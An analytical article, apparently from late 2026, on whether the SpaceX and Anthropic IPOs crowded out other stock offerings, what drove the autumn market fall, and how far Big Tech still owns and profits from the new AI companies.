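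Bending Spoons, which buys fading internet brands such as AOL, listed after SpaceX, and its shares jumped 43%, according to *Q3 2026 IPO Market Opens at Record Pace*, a post on fn2, a blog that appears to be machine-written. Semafor had named the company in June as one to watch for signs of crowding out. The chip maker Cerebras opened about 89% above its offering price on 14 May, according to fn2's *Can the Market Absorb $200 Billion More in IPO Supply?*, but it is a weaker test because it listed a month before SpaceX.

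By 8 September, US IPOs had raised $146 billion in 2026, or $71 billion without SpaceX, according to Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $44 billion. About $31 billion of the 2026 total was raised after June, and much of that probably went to the Korean memory chip maker SK hynix. Sun (2026) reported in *报告显示：全球募资额同比大幅增长* that the accounting firm EY named SK hynix's offering as one of the year's three giant IPOs, alongside those of SpaceX and Anthropic.

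### Why did fewer companies go public?

The number of IPOs looks weaker than the amount of money raised. Renaissance had counted only 121 IPOs in 2026 by 10 November, 36% fewer than at the same point in 2025, according to Institutional Investor's *It’s Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*. Of those, 82 took place in the first half, 15% fewer than a year earlier. That leaves about 39 since the end of June, about 58% fewer than the roughly 92 in the same period of 2025.

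About 30 companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, the same number as in the third quarter of 2023, when no company was selling $75 billion of stock. The decline from the summer of 2025 would be expected if SpaceX had used up investors' appetite for new stock, but that summer was also unusually busy.

The slump also began before the giant offerings. In March, Renaissance Capital's *1Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026) attributed the slump to a sell-off in technology stocks, tariffs, trouble in private lending and war in the Middle East. Investors also feared that AI would disrupt existing technology companies, and their valuations collapsed. Crowding out was most likely to hurt venture-backed technology companies, such as Databricks, because they compete most directly for the same investors. These companies were still largely absent from the IPO market in the second quarter, but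 the revival in technology IPOs had already faded in the first.

In September some companies that might have listed in 2027 were asking whether they could list in 2026 instead, an adviser at the accounting firm PwC told ION Analytics, a financial news service. A lawyer described the market as "generally open, but not for all industries." Some companies may have hurried to list before Anthropic, but they evidently thought they could find buyers three months after SpaceX's offering.

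In September, Renaissance forecast 200 IPOs for the year, but the November count put the year on course for about 145. Renaissance manages IPO funds and may lean toward optimism. But when it made the forecast, it already knew about SpaceX and expected Anthropic to list in the fall, while the drop in stocks that began in October was still unknown. The market decline is therefore a more likely reason for the shortfall than the giant offerings.

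Only nine companies went public in October, seven of them in biopharmaceuticals. By 10 November, two of those seven were trading above their offering prices. Anthropic's offering may have discouraged other companies from listing around the same time. Cambridge Associates had warned that giant offerings might have this effect. That would be a milder kind of crowding out, because a company that waits a few weeks for a quieter market still has a chance to raise money.

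OpenAI, the most prominent company to wait, gave safety and its own readiness as reasons, although price probably mattered too.

The first half looks better in counts that include more companies. The advisory firm Stout found 186 US IPOs in the first six months, 12% more than a year earlier. It counted 347 for all of 2025, compared with Renaissance's 202, so its count probably includes SPACs and very small companies. EY found that the money raised in IPOs worldwide grew by 143% in 2026, while the number of listings fell by 13%.

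### How much stock did companies add?

Net equity issuance counts IPOs and other share sales, minus buybacks. Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026) put it at $205.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $612.8 billion for the second. It was −$602.9 billion in 2023.

The quarterly figures are annual rates, which show how much stock companies would add if they kept up the quarter's pace for a whole year. The actual amounts were one-fourth as large, about $153 billion in the second quarter and $51 billion in the first. The 2023 figure covers a full year, so it needs no adjustment.

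The figures also appear to leave out financial companies. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*, published in June, lists the 2023 figure for nonfinancial companies as −$611.0 billion, which is close enough to Reuters' figure that a later revision could explain the difference. The first four figures in the table come from the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Transactions* (2026), and the last two come from Reuters.

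| Period | Net issuance by nonfinancial companies, annual rate | Actual amount in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −$584 billion | −$584 billion |
| 2023 | −$611 billion | −$611 billion |
| 2024 | −$398 billion | −$398 billion |
| 2025 | −$304 billion | −$304 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $205 billion | $51 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $613 billion | $153 billion |

The amount of stock that nonfinancial companies retired, net of new issuance, fell by half between 2023 and 2025, so the change began well before SpaceX's IPO.

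Banks, insurers and other financial companies were still retiring stock at a rate of about $251 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026, so American companies as a whole were still slightly reducing the supply of stock. If financial companies kept up that pace in the second quarter, companies of all kinds added about $90 billion of stock that quarter, or 0.13% of a $70 trillion market. This calculation leaves out exchange-traded funds, which the Fed also counts as issuers, because their new shares mostly give investors another way to own existing stocks and bonds.

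Axios' *SpaceX's arrival heralds a wave of new stock* reported in June that $389 billion of new equities had "hit the market" in the first quarter. This figure was also an annual rate, and $265 billion of it was in a separate category that the Federal Reserve calls "other equity". By the Fed's estimate at the time, nonfinancial companies had added about $31 billion of corporate stock in those three months.

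### What caused the swing?

Reuters attributed the increase in the second quarter largely to SpaceX, whose $86 billion offering was equal to most of the $102 billion rise from the first quarter. Alphabet also sold $85 billion of stock around the same time to pay for its AI expansion. The two sales totaled $171 billion, more than the net increase of $153 billion.

If the Fed counted both sales in full, all other nonfinancial companies together retired about $18 billion more stock than they issued in the second quarter, after issuing $51 billion more than they retired in the first. That would mean they bought back much more stock or sold much less. The Fed may instead have recorded part of Alphabet's sale in a later quarter or another category. Either way, the figures are not evidence that most companies had stopped buying back stock.

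Buybacks slowed mainly among technology companies building data centers. Their buybacks were 64% lower than a year earlier, according to JPMorgan Asset Management figures cited by fn2, while total buybacks in dollars reached a record. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told Reuters that US companies had been buying back about $1 trillion of stock a year. The News International reported that Meta, another company known for large buybacks, was also issuing stock to fund data centers and chips, but did not give an amount.

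Investors also put about $150 billion of new money into US stock funds in June, the most on record, according to fn2. That is close to the $160 billion combined total of SpaceX's base offering and Alphabet's sale, though it doesn't prove that the same money paid for them. A strategist at Barclays saw the inflow as a warning that investors were crowding into stocks for fear of missing out. If so, they had less money left for the autumn.

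### How far did stocks fall?

The S&P 500 reached its record on 6 October. By late November it was about 8% lower, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, was about 14% below its own high. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported on 27 November that both indexes were heading for their worst November since 2008. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,298 and the Nasdaq at 24,130. Both were almost unchanged a week later, closing at 7,297 and 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

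Chip makers fell much further. *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 39% and Intel 50% between the S&P 500's record high and 20 November.

SpaceX, Alphabet and Anthropic sold about $288 billion of new stock in 2026, including Anthropic's private sale to its suppliers. That is 0.4% of a $70 trillion market. If selling new stock worth 1% of the market lowers prices by 1% to 5%, these sales would lower prices by 0.4% to 2.1%, or between a twentieth and a quarter of the S&P 500's fall. Their share of the fall would be smaller if some of the effect was already in prices in October, when the SpaceX and Alphabet sales had been over for months.

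Also counting the shares that insiders will be free to sell later could bring the estimate closer to 8%. But Goldman Sachs had already published its $1 trillion estimate of that supply in May, and stocks still rose to a record in October. OpenAI's delay also fits this explanation poorly. Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 offering on 11 September, which reduced the supply that investors could expect that year. Stocks rose for almost four weeks afterward, but then fell with no comparable news of extra supply.

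### What happened around Anthropic's offering?

If investors sold other stocks to pay for Anthropic's shares, prices should have fallen before or during the sale, and they did. In the month to 17 November, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 lost 7.5% and a large fund of chip stocks lost 14%, according to *Anthropic Is Going Public Into a Shaky Market* (Thoelcke, 2026). On 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, the S&P 500 dropped 2% and the Nasdaq 2.2%. It was the S&P 500's fifth loss in a row, according to *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (The Straits Times, 2026).

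However, the fall was too large for the offering to be the main cause. A 2% drop in a $70 trillion market wipes out about $1.4 trillion, or 17 times the $81 billion of stock that Anthropic had just sold. That is far more than even a multiplier of 5 would imply. Investors had also known about the sale for weeks.

The drop was also too broad. Lichtenberg reported that 92% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell that day, but investors making room for an AI company would probably sell mainly other AI stocks, not nearly everything they owned. Some AI stocks also faced separate problems. AMD was down 9.2% after the investigative firm Hunterbrook said its affiliated fund was betting against the stock, according to Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026).

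The following week was the market's best in more than a year (Troise 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*), although the supply of Anthropic shares had not shrunk. If investors had sold other stocks to raise cash for Anthropic shares and stopped once they had paid, that could explain the rebound. But the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% on 4 December, when there was no giant offering to pay for.

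### Interest rates, Nvidia and doubts about AI spending

News reports usually explain a fall in stocks within hours. Few of those explanations can be checked, but some fit the pattern of prices better than others.

Higher interest rates make bonds more attractive and reduce what distant profits are worth today, so they tend to hurt expensive AI stocks most. In early December the US government was paying more than 5% to borrow for ten years, and traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week. The News International gave heavy government borrowing as one reason for the rise in rates. The government would then also be crowding out companies by competing with them for investors' savings.

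Interest rates probably made expensive stocks more vulnerable, but they don't explain the largest moves. The chance of a December rate increase was already 94% on 19 November and hardly changed while stocks rose sharply and fell again. On 4 December the government's ten-year borrowing cost dropped from 5.08% to 5.02%, because weak jobs figures led traders to expect fewer rate increases in 2027. That should have helped stocks, but the S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

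Nvidia was a more obvious cause that day. Its shares dropped 7.8% after Semafor reported that the company was likely to miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. The day before, senators had questioned Jensen Huang about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's troubles can't explain all of the autumn's decline, though, because Intel fell further.

Doubts about AI spending explain more of the pattern. AI stocks slumped in early November, before Anthropic had set its price range, because the Democrats' election victories raised the possibility that governments would pause data center construction, according to CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). On 4 December, shares in Oracle and several data center companies fell after the report that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal target, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp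 drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). These companies all depend on AI developers continuing to spend. The doubts could also pull down the whole S&P 500, since Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment had produced about half of the index's earnings growth in 2026.

In early December investors moved money from technology into health care and other cheaper sectors, and on 2 December the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, extended its longest run of gains since May 2025 (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026)). A general shortage of money would have hurt the cheaper sectors too.

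The new AI stocks may still have taken money from older ones. James Reilly of Capital Economics noted that Anthropic had sold its shares successfully while other AI stocks tumbled, and concluded that parts of the AI industry "no longer move as one". Some investors may have sold Nvidia to buy Anthropic, as Braun and Larrain's study of emerging markets would suggest, but the effect they found was only about 0.7%, far smaller than Nvidia's 39% loss. Investors who doubted that chip makers could keep up their sales might also have preferred Anthropic, which buys computing power and would benefit from lower prices.

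The cost of AI probably contributed both to the share sales and to the fall in stocks. Alphabet sold stock to pay for data centers, and Oracle said in June that it would probably sell more stock in 2027. By December, investors who doubted that this spending would pay off had driven Oracle's shares to their lowest price in more than three years. Share sales could therefore have risen while prices fell, even if the new shares did not push prices down.

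## Have the new AI stocks ended Big Tech's hold on AI investing?

By early December 2026, the new AI stocks had not ended Big Tech's hold on AI investing. American investors could buy Anthropic shares as easily as Microsoft shares, which they could not do in June, but Amazon and Alphabet together owned more than a quarter of Anthropic. Amazon alone also planned to spend more on data centers and other equipment in 2026 than the SpaceX and Anthropic IPOs had raised.

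In a Benzinga article on 11 June, the day before SpaceX began trading, Caroline Ryan argued that the listings would change how people invest in AI. Ryan wrote that investors had bought into AI through a handful of companies that provided the money and infrastructure behind the models. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had backed Anthropic, and Nvidia sold the chips. Once the developers listed, investors could own shares in them directly.

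Ryan also expected the listings to reveal how the industry's money moves in a circle. Cloud companies fund AI developers, who spend the money on computing, and that spending counts as growth for the cloud companies. Private companies can hide most of this, but listed ones must report every quarter.

The article's headline suggested that the IPOs could end Big Tech's hold on AI investing, but the text argued only that the old arrangement might be starting to change. The weaker claim has held up fairly well. The stronger one would be true only if investors had moved a lot of money out of Big Tech and the new companies were more than another way to bet on the same businesses.

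### Is there now a pure-play AI stock?

Terrats calls Anthropic the first true pure-play AI model stock that retail investors can own, which is right at least for the US market. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, many of which build their own products on its models. It has no retail or office software business to fall back on if demand for Claude disappoints.

SpaceX is only partly an AI company. AI brought in about a sixth of its revenue in 2025, and its biggest AI contract is to rent data centers to Anthropic. As an AI investment, it now resembles Amazon's cloud business at least as much as it resembles Anthropic.

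OpenAI is still private six months after its confidential filing, so stock-market investors who want a stake in it mostly have to buy Microsoft, which gives them only diluted exposure. On 4 December, Microsoft's shares were down 3.1% at midday, at $452.54, after a report that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal target, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026). The Nasdaq was down about 2% at the time, so the news may have lowered Microsoft's shares only about one percentage point more than those of the average technology company. Chip makers' shares fell further than Microsoft's.

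### Has money moved out of Big Tech?

When SpaceX listed, some individual investors sold Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle to buy it, according to Liverance (2026), in *Retail Investors Sold NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Oracle to Fund SpaceX Buys*. In early July, Dagens PS's *Skakigt för techjättar* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that American investors were moving money out of some of the "Magnificent Seven", the five Big Tech companies plus Apple and Tesla. Later that month, Globes' *כבר לא מתלהבים מ-7 המופלאות* (2026), an Israeli newspaper's version of a Wall Street Journal article, said retail investors, for years the group's keenest supporters, were looking for the next technology stars. Wall Street had a new label, the "Fab 10", according to Euronews' *Investors look beyond the 'Magnificent 7'* (2026).

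Nobody can trace each dollar from one stock to another, but the size of the offerings limits how much money can have moved. The two IPOs raised about $179 billion. Amazon was worth about $2.9 trillion in mid-November, so if its shareholders alone had paid for both offerings, they would have had to sell about 6% of their stock. Across all five Big Tech companies, the percentage would be far smaller. Purchases after the IPOs do not raise this limit, because whenever someone buys a SpaceX share, someone else sells it and has the cash to reinvest.

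Much of the $179 billion probably did not come from Big Tech shareholders. Investors put a record amount of new money into US stock funds in June, and sovereign wealth funds bought a good part of SpaceX's offering. Individuals received about 15% of the shares in Anthropic's IPO (Brady, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is a bellwether—and a warning*), or about $12 billion of the base offering. Even if they had paid for all of it by selling Amazon shares, they would have sold only 0.4% of the company.

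Index funds are moving even less. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 has to sell at most about 1.6% of its other holdings to buy Anthropic, and a fund that holds the whole market has to sell a little over 0.1%.

Investors also had reasons to leave Big Tech that were unrelated to the new stocks. *One Of The World's Biggest Money Managers Walks Away From Mag7* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the manager turned away from the Magnificent Seven in September because it doubted that AI spending would pay off. An investor with those doubts would be unlikely to move the money into Anthropic, which has promised to spend almost $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. In early December, some of the money leaving technology went into health care and other cheaper sectors.

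Switching from Big Tech to the new stocks did not reliably pay. Someone who sold Big Tech stock to buy SpaceX at its first day's close had lost 18% on the new shares by 4 December, while someone who did the same with Anthropic had gained about 23%. The result also depended on which stock they sold. Nvidia fell 39% between early October and 20 November, so an investor who swapped it for almost anything else in early October would have done better over that period.

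### Do the new stocks move on their own?

If Anthropic's shares rose and fell with Microsoft's and Nvidia's, owning them would add little variety to a portfolio. Garfinkle (2026) noted in *Anthropic is now AI's bellwether* that Anthropic closed up 17% on its first day of trading while the Nasdaq fell 2.25%. That gain is weak evidence that the shares move independently, because it is measured from an offering price set the evening before, which ordinary investors could not pay once trading began. From its first trade to the close, Anthropic fell 13%, in the same direction as the market.

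The week after Thanksgiving is better evidence. Anthropic gained about 30%, while the Nasdaq rose only 0.2%. SpaceX and Anthropic also diverged, since SpaceX soon lost part of its rebound. These moves show that the new stocks can move independently for a week, and Anthropic's small float makes such swings more likely.

Anthropic has traded for only 11 days, which is too few to say much more. Correlation measures how closely two stocks move together, and is 1 if they always move in proportion and 0 if there is no relationship. Eleven trading days provide only ten daily changes in closing price. If those changes had a correlation of 0.5 with the Nasdaq's, the usual margin of error would run from about −0.2 to almost 0.9, a range that includes both a slight tendency to move in opposite directions and moving almost exactly together.

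SpaceX has traded for about 120 days, which would narrow the range to between 0.35 and 0.6. But the stock's volatility in its first month had more to do with a shortage of tradable shares than with the company's business, so that estimate might be a poor guide to how the stock will behave in 2027.

### How much of the new companies does Big Tech own?

Big Tech's largest known stakes in the three companies were worth about $800 billion in early December. The table uses 4 December share prices for the listed companies and, for OpenAI, the price it was asking private investors to pay.

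| Owner | Company | Stake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | About $233 billion |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | 13.4% | About $212 billion |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Probably about 23% | About $290 billion |
| Alphabet | SpaceX | A little under 5% | About $73 billion |

The Anthropic percentages come from the company's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares the banks bought through the over-allotment option probably reduced each stake by less than 0.2 percentage points.

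At the $83 offering price, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth $161 billion. That is 14.6% of $1.1 trillion, but most news reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The larger valuation evidently includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those for stock options and convertible notes. Garfinkle gave both valuations at the first day's close, $1.27 trillion and $1.76 trillion.

Amazon acquired some of those notes in 2023 and 2024, and they convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon has converted only part of them. If it converted the rest, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, worth almost $420 billion at $120 a share.

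Microsoft's stake is harder to estimate. It owned about 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. OpenAI has since sold about 14% of itself to other investors. If Microsoft bought none of those shares and sold none of its own, its stake has shrunk to about 23%. That would be worth about $290 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which many private investors refused to pay, and less than $200 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion.

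Alphabet held 555 million SpaceX shares at the end of September, according to 金融界's *Alphabet三季度13F证券资产约883.46亿美元，SpaceX居持仓首位* (2026). In July it had reported that its holding was worth $94.1 billion and mostly locked up (Dina, 2026, *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares*). That works out at about $170 a share, SpaceX's price at the end of June. Mullick (2026), in *Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO*, put the stake at roughly 5%. By 4 December the stake had lost more than a fifth of its June value.

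Big Tech companies also have smaller holdings, such as the stakes Amazon and Nvidia bought in OpenAI in March and those Nvidia and Microsoft bought in Anthropic in November.

### How much Anthropic does an Amazon shareholder own?

Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, calculated how much of each Amazon share consists of Anthropic. With the slightly higher share count in the final prospectus, the sum is:

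1.94 billion Anthropic shares × $83 ÷ 10.81 billion Amazon shares ≈ $14.90 per Amazon share

Amazon closed at $267.74 on 18 November, so Anthropic made up about 5.6% of the price. An investor would have had to buy about $18,000 of Amazon stock to own $1,000 of Anthropic this way. With Anthropic at $120 a share, its part of Amazon's share price rises to about $21.50, or 8% if Amazon's price has not changed.

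Amazon is therefore a poor substitute for Anthropic stock for someone who wants to bet on Anthropic. A 10% rise in Anthropic from the offering price adds only about half a percent to Amazon's value. Amazon's shares rose 3.8% on the day Anthropic set its price, which added $107 billion to Amazon's value. Most of that rise must have had other causes, because even the difference between the bottom of Anthropic's price range and the final price of $83 was worth only $25 billion to Amazon.

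Millions of people who save through index funds, by contrast, own most of their Anthropic stake through Big Tech. Amazon and Alphabet together hold about 3.7 billion Anthropic shares, while the public bought about 1.1 billion in the IPO. A fund that owns the same fraction of every company's publicly traded shares therefore holds roughly three times as much Anthropic through Amazon and Alphabet as it does directly.

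Investors who own Anthropic indirectly, through Amazon or Alphabet stock, cannot choose when to sell the Anthropic shares. Amazon has said it is keeping its stake, so its shareholders benefit only if Amazon's stock price reflects the stake's value. Amazon and Alphabet own a large part of Anthropic, but they do not control it because their shares carry no votes.

The stakes have also made Big Tech's profits depend on how investors value the new companies. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly half of Alphabet's record $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 came from revaluing its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic. In the third quarter, however, Alphabet's SpaceX holding reduced its earnings by 55 cents a share, according to Ehsan (2026).

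So far the gains are much larger than the losses. Amazon and Alphabet have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, including $10 billion that Alphabet's Google invested alongside the IPO. At $120 a share, their stakes were worth about $445 billion, a paper gain of nearly $400 billion. That is more than four times what the public paid for shares in the IPO.

### What do the developers pay Big Tech?

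Part of the money that investors give AI developers soon reaches Big Tech as revenue. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing power. Spread evenly, they come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion a year for Amazon, together about a third of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October.

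Anthropic depends on Amazon more than Amazon depends on Anthropic. Liverance calculated that $11 billion a year was about 6% of the revenue of Amazon's cloud business. Amazon could carry on without the contract, but Anthropic would struggle to replace that much computing power quickly.

Big Tech also takes a cut of what customers spend on Claude through cloud marketplaces. Lichtenberg reported that these sales made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September, four times their share in 2023. The arrangement gets Claude to customers faster than Anthropic could on its own, but it also lets three of Anthropic's competitors see its prices and terms.

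OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are even larger relative to its sales. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that period, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. In the following three months, OpenAI brought Microsoft another $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, or from Windows licenses and Surface computers.

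OpenAI's revenue in those three months was also about $10 billion. It therefore owed Microsoft roughly as much as it earned from all its customers, and had to cover its other costs, including staff and other suppliers, largely with investors' money. The match is approximate, since companies may record the same payment in different quarters, but it explains why Microsoft's shareholders care whether OpenAI can fill a funding round. In August, *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an estimate from Microsoft's filings that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

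This is the circle Ryan described, and Anthropic's prospectus disclosed much of it. In the filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she headed the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that the stakes created the deep conflicts of interest that regulators had worried about.

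A circle of payments is not necessarily a sham, and many of the customers who paid Anthropic $17 billion in the third quarter have no connection with its investors. The risk is that the companies involved could all suffer at once. If businesses stopped increasing their AI purchases, Anthropic's shares would fall, Amazon and Alphabet would have to write down their stakes, and their cloud businesses would grow more slowly. An investor who had sold Amazon to buy Anthropic would be more exposed to this risk.

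Some of the money goes to SpaceX rather than Big Tech. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, about as much as its minimum commitment to Google but over less than half the time. Those payments link the two new stocks, so investors who own both are less diversified than they may think.

### How large are the new stocks next to Big Tech?

The newcomers already rank with the largest American companies by total value. On 4 December, SpaceX was worth about $1.7 trillion and Anthropic about $2.2 trillion, including the shares it has yet to issue. Meta was worth $1.51 trillion in June.

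The shares that investors can buy are worth far less. At 4 December prices, the stock sold in the two IPOs was worth about $220 billion, less than 8% of Amazon's value. Insiders have since become free to sell some of their shares, and they will be able to sell many more as lock-ups end. For now, a large pension fund that wanted to replace its Big Tech holdings with the new stocks would drive up their prices long before it finished buying.

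Spending shows Big Tech's weight more clearly than share prices do. By October, Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...". The four plans total as much as $740 billion, compared with nearly $700 billion planned in April.

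The $179 billion that SpaceX and Anthropic raised in their IPOs would pay for just under three months of that. Both IPOs broke the world record, but together they raised less than Amazon planned to spend in one year. Amazon and its peers can also repeat the spending because they have profits from shopping, advertising and software, although Alphabet and Meta have started selling stock as well. A developer that wants to match them has to keep persuading investors to buy shares.

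Most of this spending goes to data centers and chips, which AI developers rent. Investors who think AI will grow but can't tell which developer will win still have a good reason to own the companies that supply several of them. Amazon, for example, owns stock in Anthropic and OpenAI and also sells its own models.

### Is Anthropic now the stock by which investors judge AI?

The day after Anthropic listed, Garfinkle called it the "official weather vane" of AI. Joe Fath, a partner at the venture capital firm Eclipse, said it was very important that the shares trade well, because other AI stocks depend on the same enthusiasm. Anthropic is also the first large American AI developer with public accounts, so investors can now compare other AI companies with it. Woodson Martin, who runs the software company OutSystems, expected investors to look harder at the cost of running AI models and to demand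 proof that smaller companies can withstand competition.

Brady took the strong demand for the shares as a sign of confidence in AI. About 1,200 institutions placed orders, and more than half received no shares. But Brady also recalled Cisco, a network equipment maker that was briefly the world's most valuable company during the dot-com boom. Investors who used Cisco's share price to judge the internet were right about the internet but overpaid for the stock. The company is now worth a third less than at its peak in March 2000, although its revenue has tripled since that year.

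In its first weeks of trading, Anthropic's share price was not much of a guide to other AI stocks. It rose 30% in a week that ended with a sharp fall in AI shares, caused by news about Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI, which had no listed shares, moved the market more visibly than Anthropic did. Anthropic's first quarterly results as a listed company, due in early 2027, will be a fairer test of whether other AI stocks follow it, because investors will learn something about demand for AI that they could not have learned from Microsoft or Nvidia.

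The main argument against treating Anthropic as a replacement for Big Tech is that it relies on Big Tech for both capital and computing power. Its reliance for capital has decreased. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the IPO, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, with roughly $41 billion coming from Amazon and Google. In November, Google and Nvidia together provided $20 billion of the $118 billion Anthropic received. With almost $250 billion in hand and a listed stock to sell, it could now operate for a year or two without more money from either.

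Anthropic's need for computing power is much harder to escape. Its contracts with Google and Amazon run into the 2030s, and the company warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may prioritize their own needs or those of other developers they have invested in. If chips are scarce, Google will have to choose between its Gemini models and Anthropic, of which it owns 13%, and Anthropic's new shareholders will have no say. Alphabet's shareholders stand to gain something either way.
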